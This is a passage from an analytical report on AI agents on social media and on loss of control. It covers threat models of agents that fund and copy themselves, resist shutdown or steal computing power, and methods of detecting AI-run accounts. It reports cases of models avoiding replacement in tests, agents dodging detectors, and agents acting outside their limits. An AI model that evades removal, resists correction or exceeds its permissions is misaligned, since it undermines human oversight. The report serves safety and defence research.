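| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones | As at level 3, but the agent adapts to each countermeasure |

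Truth Terminal became rich on paper but never got past level 1, because Ayrey could stop it at any time. The agents on iLands are attempting level 2 with a subsidy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Moltbook and a project called Conway as signs that existing agents can earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and reports fears that some could become a "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". But earning cryptocurrency doesn't show that an agent covers all its costs, and owners normally pay for the computing that Moltbook agents use.

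METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its rogue replication threat model in November 2024, before Moltbook existed. In this scenario, a developer loses control of a model, perhaps because someone steals it. Copies of the model then make money, possibly through scams, and use it to buy computing power. They hide in scattered groups of computers that the authorities struggle to find. METR found no decisive barrier to this if the model is capable enough.

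Qu and colleagues start from a developer who launches the agent on purpose. They suggest three ways to divide the money: each copy keeps what it earns, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to come first. With a shared wallet, the developer could stop the copies by withdrawing the funds, so it may be possible to shut down the earliest agents of this kind, but the developer would profit from leaving them running.

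The developer also sets the agent's main goal, and Qu and colleagues assume that the agent never changes it. Even an ordinary goal could cause harm. An agent told to keep earning money might discover that fraud pays better than honest work. It might also hire people for jobs in the physical world through a site such as RentAHuman, which already lets agents do this. Training a model to respect the law would make fraud less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

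The AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation, has tested some of the skills an agent would need to copy itself. Its RepliBench tests include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto the new computers and keeping access to them.

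An agent would have to complete these stages in order. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, it would get through all four only 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). Twenty attempts would give it about a 94 per cent chance of at least one success, though a failed attempt might alert somebody. The tests are also easier than the real tasks. The AI Security Institute cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself across the internet or that it would try to do so spontaneously. But models have improved a lot since summer 2025, so they may now be better at the later stages.

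Keeping the copies running is probably the step most likely to fail. Every copy needs a model, and if it rents one from an AI company, the company can cut it off. A copy can avoid this by running an open model, which anyone can download, but the Singapore Consensus puts open models three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Large models also need specialised servers, which are harder to hide on than the home computers that ordinary malware infects.

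This link would be stronger if better open models ran on cheaper hardware, or if more companies accepted cryptocurrency for server rentals without asking who was paying. An agent could use either without having any followers.

### Starting copies faster than people remove them

For an agent to persist at level 3, copies must start faster than people remove them. Suppose that each running copy starts new ones at a rate of s per day and that people remove copies at a rate of r per day. The number of copies after t days is then

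N(t) = N(0) × e^((s − r) × t)

Suppose there are 100 copies of an agent, new copies start at a rate of 5 per cent a day, and defenders remove copies at 8 per cent a day. After 30 days, about 41 are left (100 × e^−0.9). With the rates swapped, there are about 246 (100 × e^0.9). Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy at once, as long as they can keep removing copies faster than new ones start for long enough.

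The starting rate depends partly on how much profit each copy makes. A copy that only breaks even can't pay for another. If a copy earns $1 a day more than it costs to run, and setting up another costs $20, it can pay for a new copy every 20 days, which is a growth rate of 5 per cent a day. Reaching 8 per cent would take a profit of $1.60 a day.

The formula assumes that these rates never change. After a year at the faster rate, there would be 5.7 million copies. Running them would cost about $137 million a day at a dollar an hour each, the price Qu and colleagues cite for one cheap model. The copies would be competing for the same customers long before then, and their earnings would fall.

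Luck matters more when there are few copies. Suppose each copy independently starts others at a rate of 8 per cent and disappears at a rate of 5 per cent. A population that begins with one copy still has a five in eight chance of eventually dying out. With ten copies at the start, the chance is below 1 per cent (0.625¹⁰), so removing copies early is far more effective than removing them late.

The most serious omission is that copies wouldn't disappear independently. All 246 might rent the same company's model, use the same wallet or have the same flaw in their software. If they shared a model, its developer could remove every copy in an afternoon. An agent could spread its copies across several models and server companies, but it would have to work properly on all of them.

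Malicious accounts can also become harder to remove. In one simulation by Ren and colleagues, a detector based on GPT-4 regularly checked accounts and banned those it classified as malicious. The surviving agents responded to the bans by imitating ordinary conversation, and the detector then caught a smaller share of them. Real defenders could improve the detector, so the removal rate might go up or down.

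The formula counts copies and doesn't measure harm. A group of 246 agents that sell articles for $25 would be a nuisance, but one agent with exceptional hacking ability might do more damage than all of them, even if it never copied itself.

### Fleets under one operator

The second chain doesn't require the agents to escape, because they do what somebody wants. Doublespeed has already shown that one company can run hundreds of accounts. Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms of agents could damage democracy, and Ren and colleagues used a simulation to study fraud.

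In that simulation, malicious agents played buyers and sellers in an online market. They could post fake reviews, inflate sales figures and attack honest competitors. Groups without a leader made more sales and profit than groups with one. When the researchers attached a warning to everything the malicious agents had published, the fraudulent sellers' profits stopped growing. No real platform could label every fraud correctly, so this is a best case for warnings. The customers were AI agents too, and most of the experiments used a small model with 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much money a fleet could take from people.

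Turning attention into lasting power is much harder than earning money from it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's effect on opinions had mostly worn off five to ten months later. That is less reassuring in an election, because voters only need to hold the new opinion on the day they vote. A temporary one-point shift could change the result of a close enough race. But the operator would first have to reach the right voters, opponents could run their own fleets of agents, and the winner would still face courts and later elections.

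Control of a popular AI assistant would make this chain much more dangerous. The owner could try to persuade people in millions of private conversations, without needing fake accounts or a favourable ranking system. Even this would not guarantee success, because hidden persuasion did little in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. But open conversations worked much better, and an owner could arrange many of them.

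### Supporters who resist a shutdown

The third chain begins with attachment, which is already common. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, the AI Security Institute found that 33 per cent had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year and 4 per cent did so daily. The institute also studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. Users normally published about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage the number rose more than thirtyfold. Many described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep.

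Forum members are probably more attached than most users, and a post about withdrawal symptoms isn't a diagnosis. But nobody had to organise these people, and the same may be true of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which succeeded only temporarily.

For this to become a loss of control, the model must also have a flaw that its developer wants to correct. The Singapore Consensus cites experiments in which models used their limited abilities to avoid replacement in test scenarios. There is no good evidence of a model recruiting supporters to avoid replacement, so this step has the weakest support if the threat requires a plan.

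A model may gain defenders without recruiting them. Suppose a developer trains a model on users' reactions and it becomes very good at pleasing them. The developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, and the only quick correction also changes the personality that people like. Users who know nothing about the flaw would resist the correction, and the developer would have to choose between fixing the model and keeping those customers.

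Supporters would have much more power over an open model. OpenAI controlled access to GPT-4o, so its supporters could only complain. With their own copies, they could keep using the model after its developer withdrew it. A supporter could also rent a server and show the hosting company an identity document, which would solve two of the hardest problems for a self-sovereign agent. This may be the most plausible way for a social media following to make an AI system hard to shut down.

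### Many ordinary agents and no culprit

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI system has to escape, deceive anyone or seek power. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them openly, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

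If AI does most of the work, the second reason disappears and the first gets weaker. A strike has no force if the company doesn't need the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. A company that refuses to replace people loses business to its competitors.

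Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, where people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to afford land, energy or food. The relative kind would be easy to miss. If AI systems directed 1 per cent of an economy and their part grew by 20 per cent a year, while the part directed by people grew by 2 per cent, the AI part would be larger after about 28 years. People would also be about 75 per cent richer than at the start, so many might see no reason to object.

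Social media offers a small example of the same pressure. A person who writes every post by hand competes with operators who publish thousands, and may start using AI just to keep up. No single account takes away that person's audience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deploying companies and users.

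So far, however, the money from AI-generated content goes to people. The Mississippi creator of the outrage posts took income from other people, so humanity as a whole lost none. The weakest step in the chain is the one where people lose the ability to change course, because they still own the companies, pass the laws and can tax the profits. That step would become more likely if agents owned property, or made most investment decisions without their owners checking them.

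*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a fair criticism of a process that might take decades, since a war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt it. But progress only needs to continue until AI is good and cheap enough to replace most workers, and a pause after that point wouldn't give the workers their influence back.

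### Theft as a faster route

An AI system with harmful goals might steal money and computing power instead of gaining followers. In early 2026, it seemed unlikely that an AI system could do this alone. According to TechInformed, that year's International AI Safety Report found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people.

By December that was out of date. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help.

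| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An agent could pay for a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra with seven $25 commissions. By comparison, Truth Terminal needed months, and help from a famous venture capitalist, to make its fortune on paper.

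The test left out several obstacles. The institute switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, which a thief using the public version would have to get around. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the earlier model failed against fully hardened targets. It scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but 52 per cent at evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score there. Its skill at breaking in had therefore improved much faster than its skill at staying hidden.

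That difference matters for the persistence condition. Theft could raise the rate at which copies start, because stolen computing power is free. It would also raise the rate at which they are removed, since the victims, their security companies and the police would all have a reason to look for them. Few people would have a reason to look for an agent that sells articles. An agent might do best to combine the methods by using stolen money to rent servers in the ordinary way, though somebody might then trace the money.

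Theft looks faster than building an audience and more dependent on the model's own ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's result means that a lack of technical skill is no longer a good reason to expect theft to fail. The result doesn't show that a model would steal without instructions, or that it could keep and spend what it took.

### Work for people who want it done

Agents may not need to steal either, because people are voluntarily giving them access to money and computers. The AI Security Institute examined over 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Earlier tools mostly let agents read and analyse data, but between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new ones let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets or trading.

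An agent that works inside a company can reach servers, passwords and private data without a public account or any income. If it works for an AI developer, it may have access to more computing power than a self-funding agent could rent in years. It would still have to misuse that access without anyone stopping it, but it would already be past the identity checks and payment problems that hold back the first chain.

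Reported incidents of agents going too far support this concern. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 reports of incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 13 of them the agent carried on when it should have stopped, and in 20 the surrounding system allowed an action outside the agent's limits to take effect. These incidents weren't catastrophes, and companies may report only some of what happens. The reports suggest that careless permissions, which developers can fix today, are a large part of the problem.

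People may also hand over control knowingly. The Singapore Consensus warns that loss of control could occur because someone decides to release a highly autonomous system, without the system having to escape. Someone might release one for profit, as an experiment or out of conviction.

Social media is therefore unlikely to be the best route to computing power, or even to money. Its main advantage is in finding people. An agent that needs a donor, a customer or somebody to rent a server in their own name can ask thousands of strangers in public, and only one has to agree.

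### The sceptics' objections

Sceptics doubt that developers would build an agent they couldn't control, since they would also lose the profits. Qu and colleagues reply that independence protects an agent's income from account bans and other platform decisions. That explains why an operator would spread an agent across several companies, but not why the operator would give up control. Their better reply is that some people release software as an experiment or for ideological reasons, as the creators of Bitcoin and the GNU project did, and may not care about the profits.

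Another objection is that cloud companies, platforms and governments control everything an agent needs. Qu and colleagues answer that this control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can move between companies and countries. But their own condition for persistence depends on rates. If companies remove 8 per cent of copies a day and new copies add only 5 per cent, the agents will die out, even though no company has made it impossible to run them. Similarly, the law may not deter an anonymous developer who has already abandoned the agent, but it can require a server company to remove the copies.

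Such agents may appear but stay too rare to matter. Qu and colleagues note that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also began at the fringe. The comparison is only partly convincing, because those programs needed almost no computing power and could run unnoticed on millions of machines, while a capable AI agent is much more expensive to run. But an agent can also do far more than a fixed program, so a small number could matter if they had the skills that GPT-6.2 Astra showed in the Zero Energy test.

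The most general objection is that current systems aren't capable enough. The Singapore Consensus agrees that they can't yet cause a loss of control, although it finds growing evidence for each ability involved. It takes that judgement from the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which also found that AI systems couldn't carry out long cyberattacks autonomously. Two models have now done so in tests, so the February judgement is weak evidence about what December's models can do.

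## Detecting AI-run accounts from their behaviour on a platform

A platform must find an AI-run account among millions of others before it can remove the account. It does this with a detector, which is software that takes in data about an account and produces a score, usually an estimate of how likely the account is to be a bot.

Detectors can use an account's profile, the times and text of its posts, and its position in the network of follows and replies. Unlike outsiders, the platform can also see the device and internet address behind each login. Hundreds of accounts that log in from one device are suspicious even if their posts look unrelated.

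Developers usually train a detector on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. Training adjusts the detector until its scores fit the labels, and the developers then test it on labelled accounts they held back. Finally, someone chooses a threshold score above which an account counts as a bot. A lower threshold catches more bots but also wrongly flags more humans.

### Botometer and the fox8 botnet

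For years the best-known detector was Botometer, from Indiana University, which used over 1,000 features to score Twitter accounts from 0 to 5. Researchers tested these detectors on increasingly large collections of labelled accounts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) traces the collections back to a 2017 dataset, which showed that existing classifiers did much worse on spam accounts designed to look human. By 2022 the largest collection had close to a million accounts, but it was compiled before ChatGPT's release.

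Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described one of the first networks of bots to use a language model. They searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. In a sample of 100 accounts that had posted the phrase, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But 1,140 accounts linked to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. These accounts followed and replied to one another, used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

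Botometer rated nearly all the bots in fox8, a botnet that ran on a language model, as human. This didn't surprise Yang and Menczer, because Botometer was trained before ChatGPT came out. The operator exposed the botnet by posting the model's refusals, so fox8 shows what a careless operator's bots look like. Researchers still use fox8 as a benchmark in 2026 because they have few other collections of real bots that run on language models.

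### Classifiers of single accounts

TRACE-Bot (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a classifier that combines several kinds of evidence. It first takes in the profile, including the account's age, biography and follower count. It then turns the account's history into a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and compresses the string like a computer file. A repetitive history takes up less space than a varied one, so the compressed size roughly measures how mechanical the account's behaviour is. Two other programs estimate how likely each post is to be AI-written. A neural network combines all this into a probability that the account is a bot.

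TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46 per cent of accounts in a dataset of the fox8 bots and an equal number of humans, and 97.5 per cent in BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated bots. These scores are weak evidence that it would detect other kinds of bot, because Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test accounts, so the test bots came from the same source as the training bots. TRACE-Bot also did just as well on fox8, and slightly better on BotSim-24, when it used only the accounts' profiles and ignored their posts and activity. Many fox8 profiles mention cryptocurrency, and the human accounts came from older datasets. A classifier could therefore get a high score by learning what crypto spammers' profiles looked like in 2023, which wouldn't help it recognise Truth Terminal or an agent that sells articles.

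Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar accounts. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of existing detectors on data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots didn't run on language models and had learned by trial and error to spread a message without getting suspended. The detectors, which had not seen these bots before, were right only 39 to 56 per cent of the time, and one labelled every account a bot.

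Detectors that use the network of connections between accounts have the same problem. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) found that they were accurate in the communities they had trained on but did significantly worse in new ones. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) mentions differences in topic, platform, collection period and bot behaviour among the possible reasons. Accuracy on a single dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would do on future accounts.

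### Detectors of AI-written text

Some text detectors need no training examples. They use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, since AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others learn the difference from labelled examples. Both kinds have less evidence to use when a text is short. *CrisisFake* (2026) notes that most early benchmarks used longer English prose, which makes them a poor guide to how well detectors work on social media.

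Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, built a harder test for detectors. They took 73,521 messages by real Reddit and Telegram users, in 17 languages, and had two language models write replies in those users' styles. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

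| Detector | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on single fox8 posts | AUC on whole fox8 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Classifier trained on the MultiSocial dataset | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Best new classifier for each test | 0.969 | 0.722 | 0.989 |

Two existing detectors were nearly perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but not much better than chance on single posts from fox8. The new classifiers also lost accuracy, but less.

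The last column is more encouraging. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all the posts by each account, so a few misleading posts mattered less. With 20 posts per account, one of their classifiers reached an AUC of about 0.97. The more an AI-run account posts, the more evidence investigators have. But the fox8 bots are old and had revealed that they were AI-run, and Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may work less well on more advanced bots. They also found that text from the larger of their two language models was harder to detect, and both models are much weaker than the best of late 2026.

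Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't show whether a person or an AI runs an account. A person might use AI to translate a post or correct its grammar, and the 76 people in Yang and Menczer's sample had mostly just shared something ChatGPT wrote.

### Looking for accounts that act together

Coordinated accounts can each look normal while the group does not. A coordination detector therefore compares accounts with one another, usually in four steps:

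1. Choose a trace that coordinated accounts might share, such as identical text, the same links, similar posting times or posts with the same meaning.
2. Count how often each pair of accounts shares it.
3. Adjust the count for how much the two accounts post.
4. Give a high score to accounts with several strong ties.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, make the adjustment with this formula:

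strength of tie = matching posts ÷ √(posts by first account × posts by second account)

Suppose two small channels publish 100 posts each and 20 of them match. Their tie has a strength of 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 40 matches get only 0.02. When matches were not divided by the number of posts, large news channels ranked above the real campaigns because they covered the same events.

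Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors by planting AI-written campaigns among real messages from 195 Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, so they knew which channels were involved. Each campaign used 5 to 20 channels to spread an invented story. The methods based on identical text, links and timing each worked very well when a campaign left the trace that method was designed to detect, but otherwise did no better than chance.

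Comparing the meaning of posts worked better. This method turns each post into a list of numbers, so posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It found every busy campaign, including those that mixed the two languages, but mostly failed on quiet ones. In those tests, an analyst checking the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

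Lowering the threshold caught more of the quiet campaigns but also flagged more ordinary channels. In the hardest case, a threshold that caught 80 per cent of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6 per cent of the ordinary ones. With ten campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones, that is eight correct flags and about 32 mistakes. The detector wrongly flagged 30 per cent of alternative-geopolitics channels and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Another detector, which compared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the crisis period. Some of these groups are tiny, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But channels that repeat the same news agencies or government sources do look coordinated, and a platform that banned them automatically would punish particular political communities.

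Detection was even harder in a simulated version of Telegram where AI wrote everything. By the detector's measure, ordinary AI-run channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels did, and none of the methods could pick out the campaign. The same may happen on a site like Moltbook, where agents tend to repeat themselves.

Agents can also appear to coordinate because they have similar jobs. In September 2026, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that thousands of agents, which described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research, had been writing on a small German-language wiki. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) tried to measure how much they coordinated. Its first analysis found a pattern that chance would produce about once in 2,000 tries, but the paper then demonstrates four pitfalls in this kind of analysis. For example,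 agents with the same research task might edit the same page at the same time without communicating.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when the accounts it looks for are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are targets, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other accounts (its false positive rate). It would correctly flag 900 accounts and wrongly flag 49,950.

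It finds 900 targets, but it also flags 49,950 other accounts (5 per cent of 999,000). Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are targets, is

900 ÷ (900 + 49,950) ≈ 1.8 per cent

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of AI-run accounts and 95 per cent of other accounts. If one account in 1,000 is AI-run, about 98 per cent of the accounts it flags will be false positives. In a laboratory test with 1,000 AI-run accounts and 1,000 others, only about 5 per cent of flagged accounts would be false positives. Research datasets often contain as many bots as humans, so their results can hide how often a detector would flag the wrong accounts on a real platform.

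Yang and Menczer built a detector from OpenAI's text classifier, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. It did well on a dataset that was half bots, but when they tried it on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 of them. They examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Some people had got high scores for posting just "thank you" or "amen".

A second check on the flagged accounts helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table assumes that every check has the same error rates.

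| | Targets still flagged | Others still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| After two | 810 | 2,498 | 24% |
| After three | 729 | 125 | 85% |

The second check also makes human review more practical. At five minutes per account, reviewing everything the first check flagged would take about 4,200 hours, while reviewing only the accounts still flagged after the second would take about 280. But each check misses some targets, and three checks together miss more than a quarter of them.

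Real checks are rarely independent. A second check that relies on the same profile data as the first will tend to flag the same innocent people. If it flagged half of the people the first check had wrongly flagged, instead of one in twenty, precision would rise only from 1.8 to about 3 per cent.

Human reports may be a good second check on automated detectors because people seem to notice different things. In the experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analysed, people and detectors agreed about as often as chance would predict. Bots made up 47 per cent of the accounts that people reported once and 86 per cent of those reported four times, though only seven accounts had four reports. After further training on accounts from the experiment, the best combination of detectors had a precision of 83 per cent, and adding human reports raised this to 87 per cent. More than a quarter of the accounts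 were bots, so the same combination would have a much lower precision on a platform where bots are rare. People also never reported 38 of the 80 bots.

### What NATO's researchers bought

Outsiders can test a platform's defences by buying fake activity and seeing how much of it disappears. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, does this regularly. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, between September and November 2025. The researchers opened 28 fake accounts, published 126 non-political posts and paid ten providers to promote them. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from about 30,000 fake accounts.

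The total price of this package is unclear. The main text gives €252, but an analysis of the payments lists ten transfers worth about $230, which may be what the package cost. Either total works out at about a quarter of a cent per interaction. The summary instead gives €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, in which the researchers got 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130 and 17,442 fake comments for €121, a total of €251. Fake accounts cost from less than one euro cent on Instagram to about 72 cents on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

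Facebook blocked the new accounts that the researchers opened by hand, while Bluesky allowed them. Both platforms immediately suspended accounts that a program had created. The researchers later checked how much of the bought activity remained.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake activity removed after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
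| Bluesky | 55% | None |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |

(The study gives two different figures for TikTok.) On average, platforms removed 50.4 per cent of the fake accounts, up from 13 per cent in 2024. But deleting an account often left its likes and comments in place. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of their activity, so a post could still look popular after the platform had removed the bots that promoted it.

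When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the remaining accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them. X removed only 2.5 per cent, perhaps because its own systems had already caught the more obvious ones. TikTok could evidently recognise fake activity when it was pointed out, because it removed it from the posts that the researchers showed it, but it left similar activity on other posts.

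These results are mostly about cheap bots that like and share other people's posts. A heartbeat agent that writes its own posts and talks to people leaves different traces, so a platform that removes 82 per cent of those bots might catch a larger or smaller share of these agents.

### Platforms' own figures and labels

Meta took action against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). Over the same period, its estimate of the fake share of daily active users rose from about 4 to 5 per cent. The increase in removals may therefore mean that people tried to create more fake accounts, not that fewer got through. The counts also include many accounts that have nothing to do with AI.

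If 5 per cent of accounts are fake, the detector in the earlier example would have a precision of about 49 per cent, instead of 1.8 per cent. Meta can therefore find fake accounts in general with a much less accurate detector than it would need for a rare kind, such as self-funding agents.

Precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, is a more informative measure of Meta's mistakes than the share of all content that it wrongly removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the latter at less than 0.1 per cent in one quarter, but this is out of hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1 per cent of 200 billion is 200 million. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision as about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, so about one in eleven of Facebook's actions was a mistake. These precision figures cover all kinds of rule-breaking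 content, and Meta's precision on bots alone could be higher or lower.

Labels could make some detection unnecessary. X lets operators mark an account as automated, and TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated content. But an operator who wants followers to believe in an invented person has an obvious reason not to use them. Much AI content on TikTok goes unlabelled, as Doublespeed's accounts did at first. A label on a video also describes how somebody made it, not who or what runs the account. (The next section covers laws that require disclosure.)

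### Automated, deceptive or acting alone

Detection studies often use the word "bot" as if it answered three different questions.

| Question | What outsiders can see | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the account automated? | Speed, repetition, the style of many posts | The platform's login and software records |
| Is it deceptive? | Stolen photos, false biographies, hidden links to other accounts | The operator's identity and purpose |
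| Is it acting without a person's direction? | Very little | Instructions, rejected drafts and approval records |

An account can be automated without deceiving anyone. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) studied Social.AI, an app that surrounds each user with openly AI followers. A person can also run a deceptive account without automation by typing every post under a false name. The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit were deceptive and their comments were AI-written, but a researcher checked each one.

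Outsiders can often tell with reasonable confidence whether an account is automated, especially if it has posted a lot or posts too fast for a person. They can sometimes tell whether it is deceptive. A stolen selfie shows that a profile is false, but similar posts may be innocent. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not all coordination is manipulation, and cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the patterns of an information campaign without direct human control. Coordination therefore doesn't prove that a person is directing the accounts.

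The third question is usually impossible to answer from outside. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that wrote posts, made pictures and published everything on seven platforms with no human help after the initial setup. The researchers had described in advance what kinds of posts they wanted, but an agent that chose its own subjects could have produced exactly the same feed. Li's timing method on Moltbook can't distinguish these two cases either. This is the most important question for the threat models in the previous section, and we can't answer it by building a better bot detector.

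Researchers lost much of the data they used to detect AI-run accounts from their behaviour when Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Outsiders can no longer routinely collect the follower lists and posting histories that a tool like Botometer needs. Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their study or find new botnets in the same way. Trokhymovych and colleagues worked mostly from text, and their Reddit data ended in 2018.

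Platforms publish some information themselves, but unevenly. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X published no new enforcement figures during their experiment and that Meta reported account removals for Facebook but not Instagram. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced that it would publish these reports twice a year instead of quarterly from 2026. Meta still shares technical traces of the operations it removes, which help researchers look for the same operators elsewhere. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) includes cases from Russia, Iran, Israel and several European countries. The traces can't show how many operations Meta missed. Estimating that would require a random sample of accounts and the login data to check them.

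## Tracing the operator, the money and the computing power

Posts alone rarely show whether a person is directing an account. But an agent needs a model, a computer and a way to pay for them, and the companies that supply these keep records. Those records are often better evidence than the posts, though no single company has all of them.

### What AI companies know

When an agent runs on a model that a company hosts, each heartbeat sends the company nearly all the information the agent uses, including its persona, its notes, its owner's instructions and the posts it has just read. The company also has the model's answers, including unpublished drafts, and knows which customer paid. As long as it keeps these logs, the company may be able to work out who chose the account's goal and who wrote the posts.

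Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. The classifiers helped investigators find the operator of the 100 or so fake political personas discussed earlier. AI companies can also find an operation sooner than platforms can. Orlando radio station WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that platforms can detect an operation once posts circulate, but "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built".

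Some clues to the operator never reach the platform. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group that wrote its prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for text in English and Chinese. Someone reading the English posts on a social network would have seen no sign of the Chinese prompts.

A company that finds misuse can ban the customer, improve its safeguards and warn other companies or the authorities. Anthropic did all three in response to cases it describes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). But in one of those cases, an attacker spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, a secret code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The attacker's activity would at first have appeared in the logs as the victim's.

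Logs also cover only the part of an operation that uses the company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that an investigation into AI-written posts uncovered a much larger operation built around a website. OpenAI's models had not written the website's content, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. In another Russian operation, much of the published material came from people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

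Operators can also split the work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI had the prompts, and another company presumably had the videos.

### Matching an account to a log

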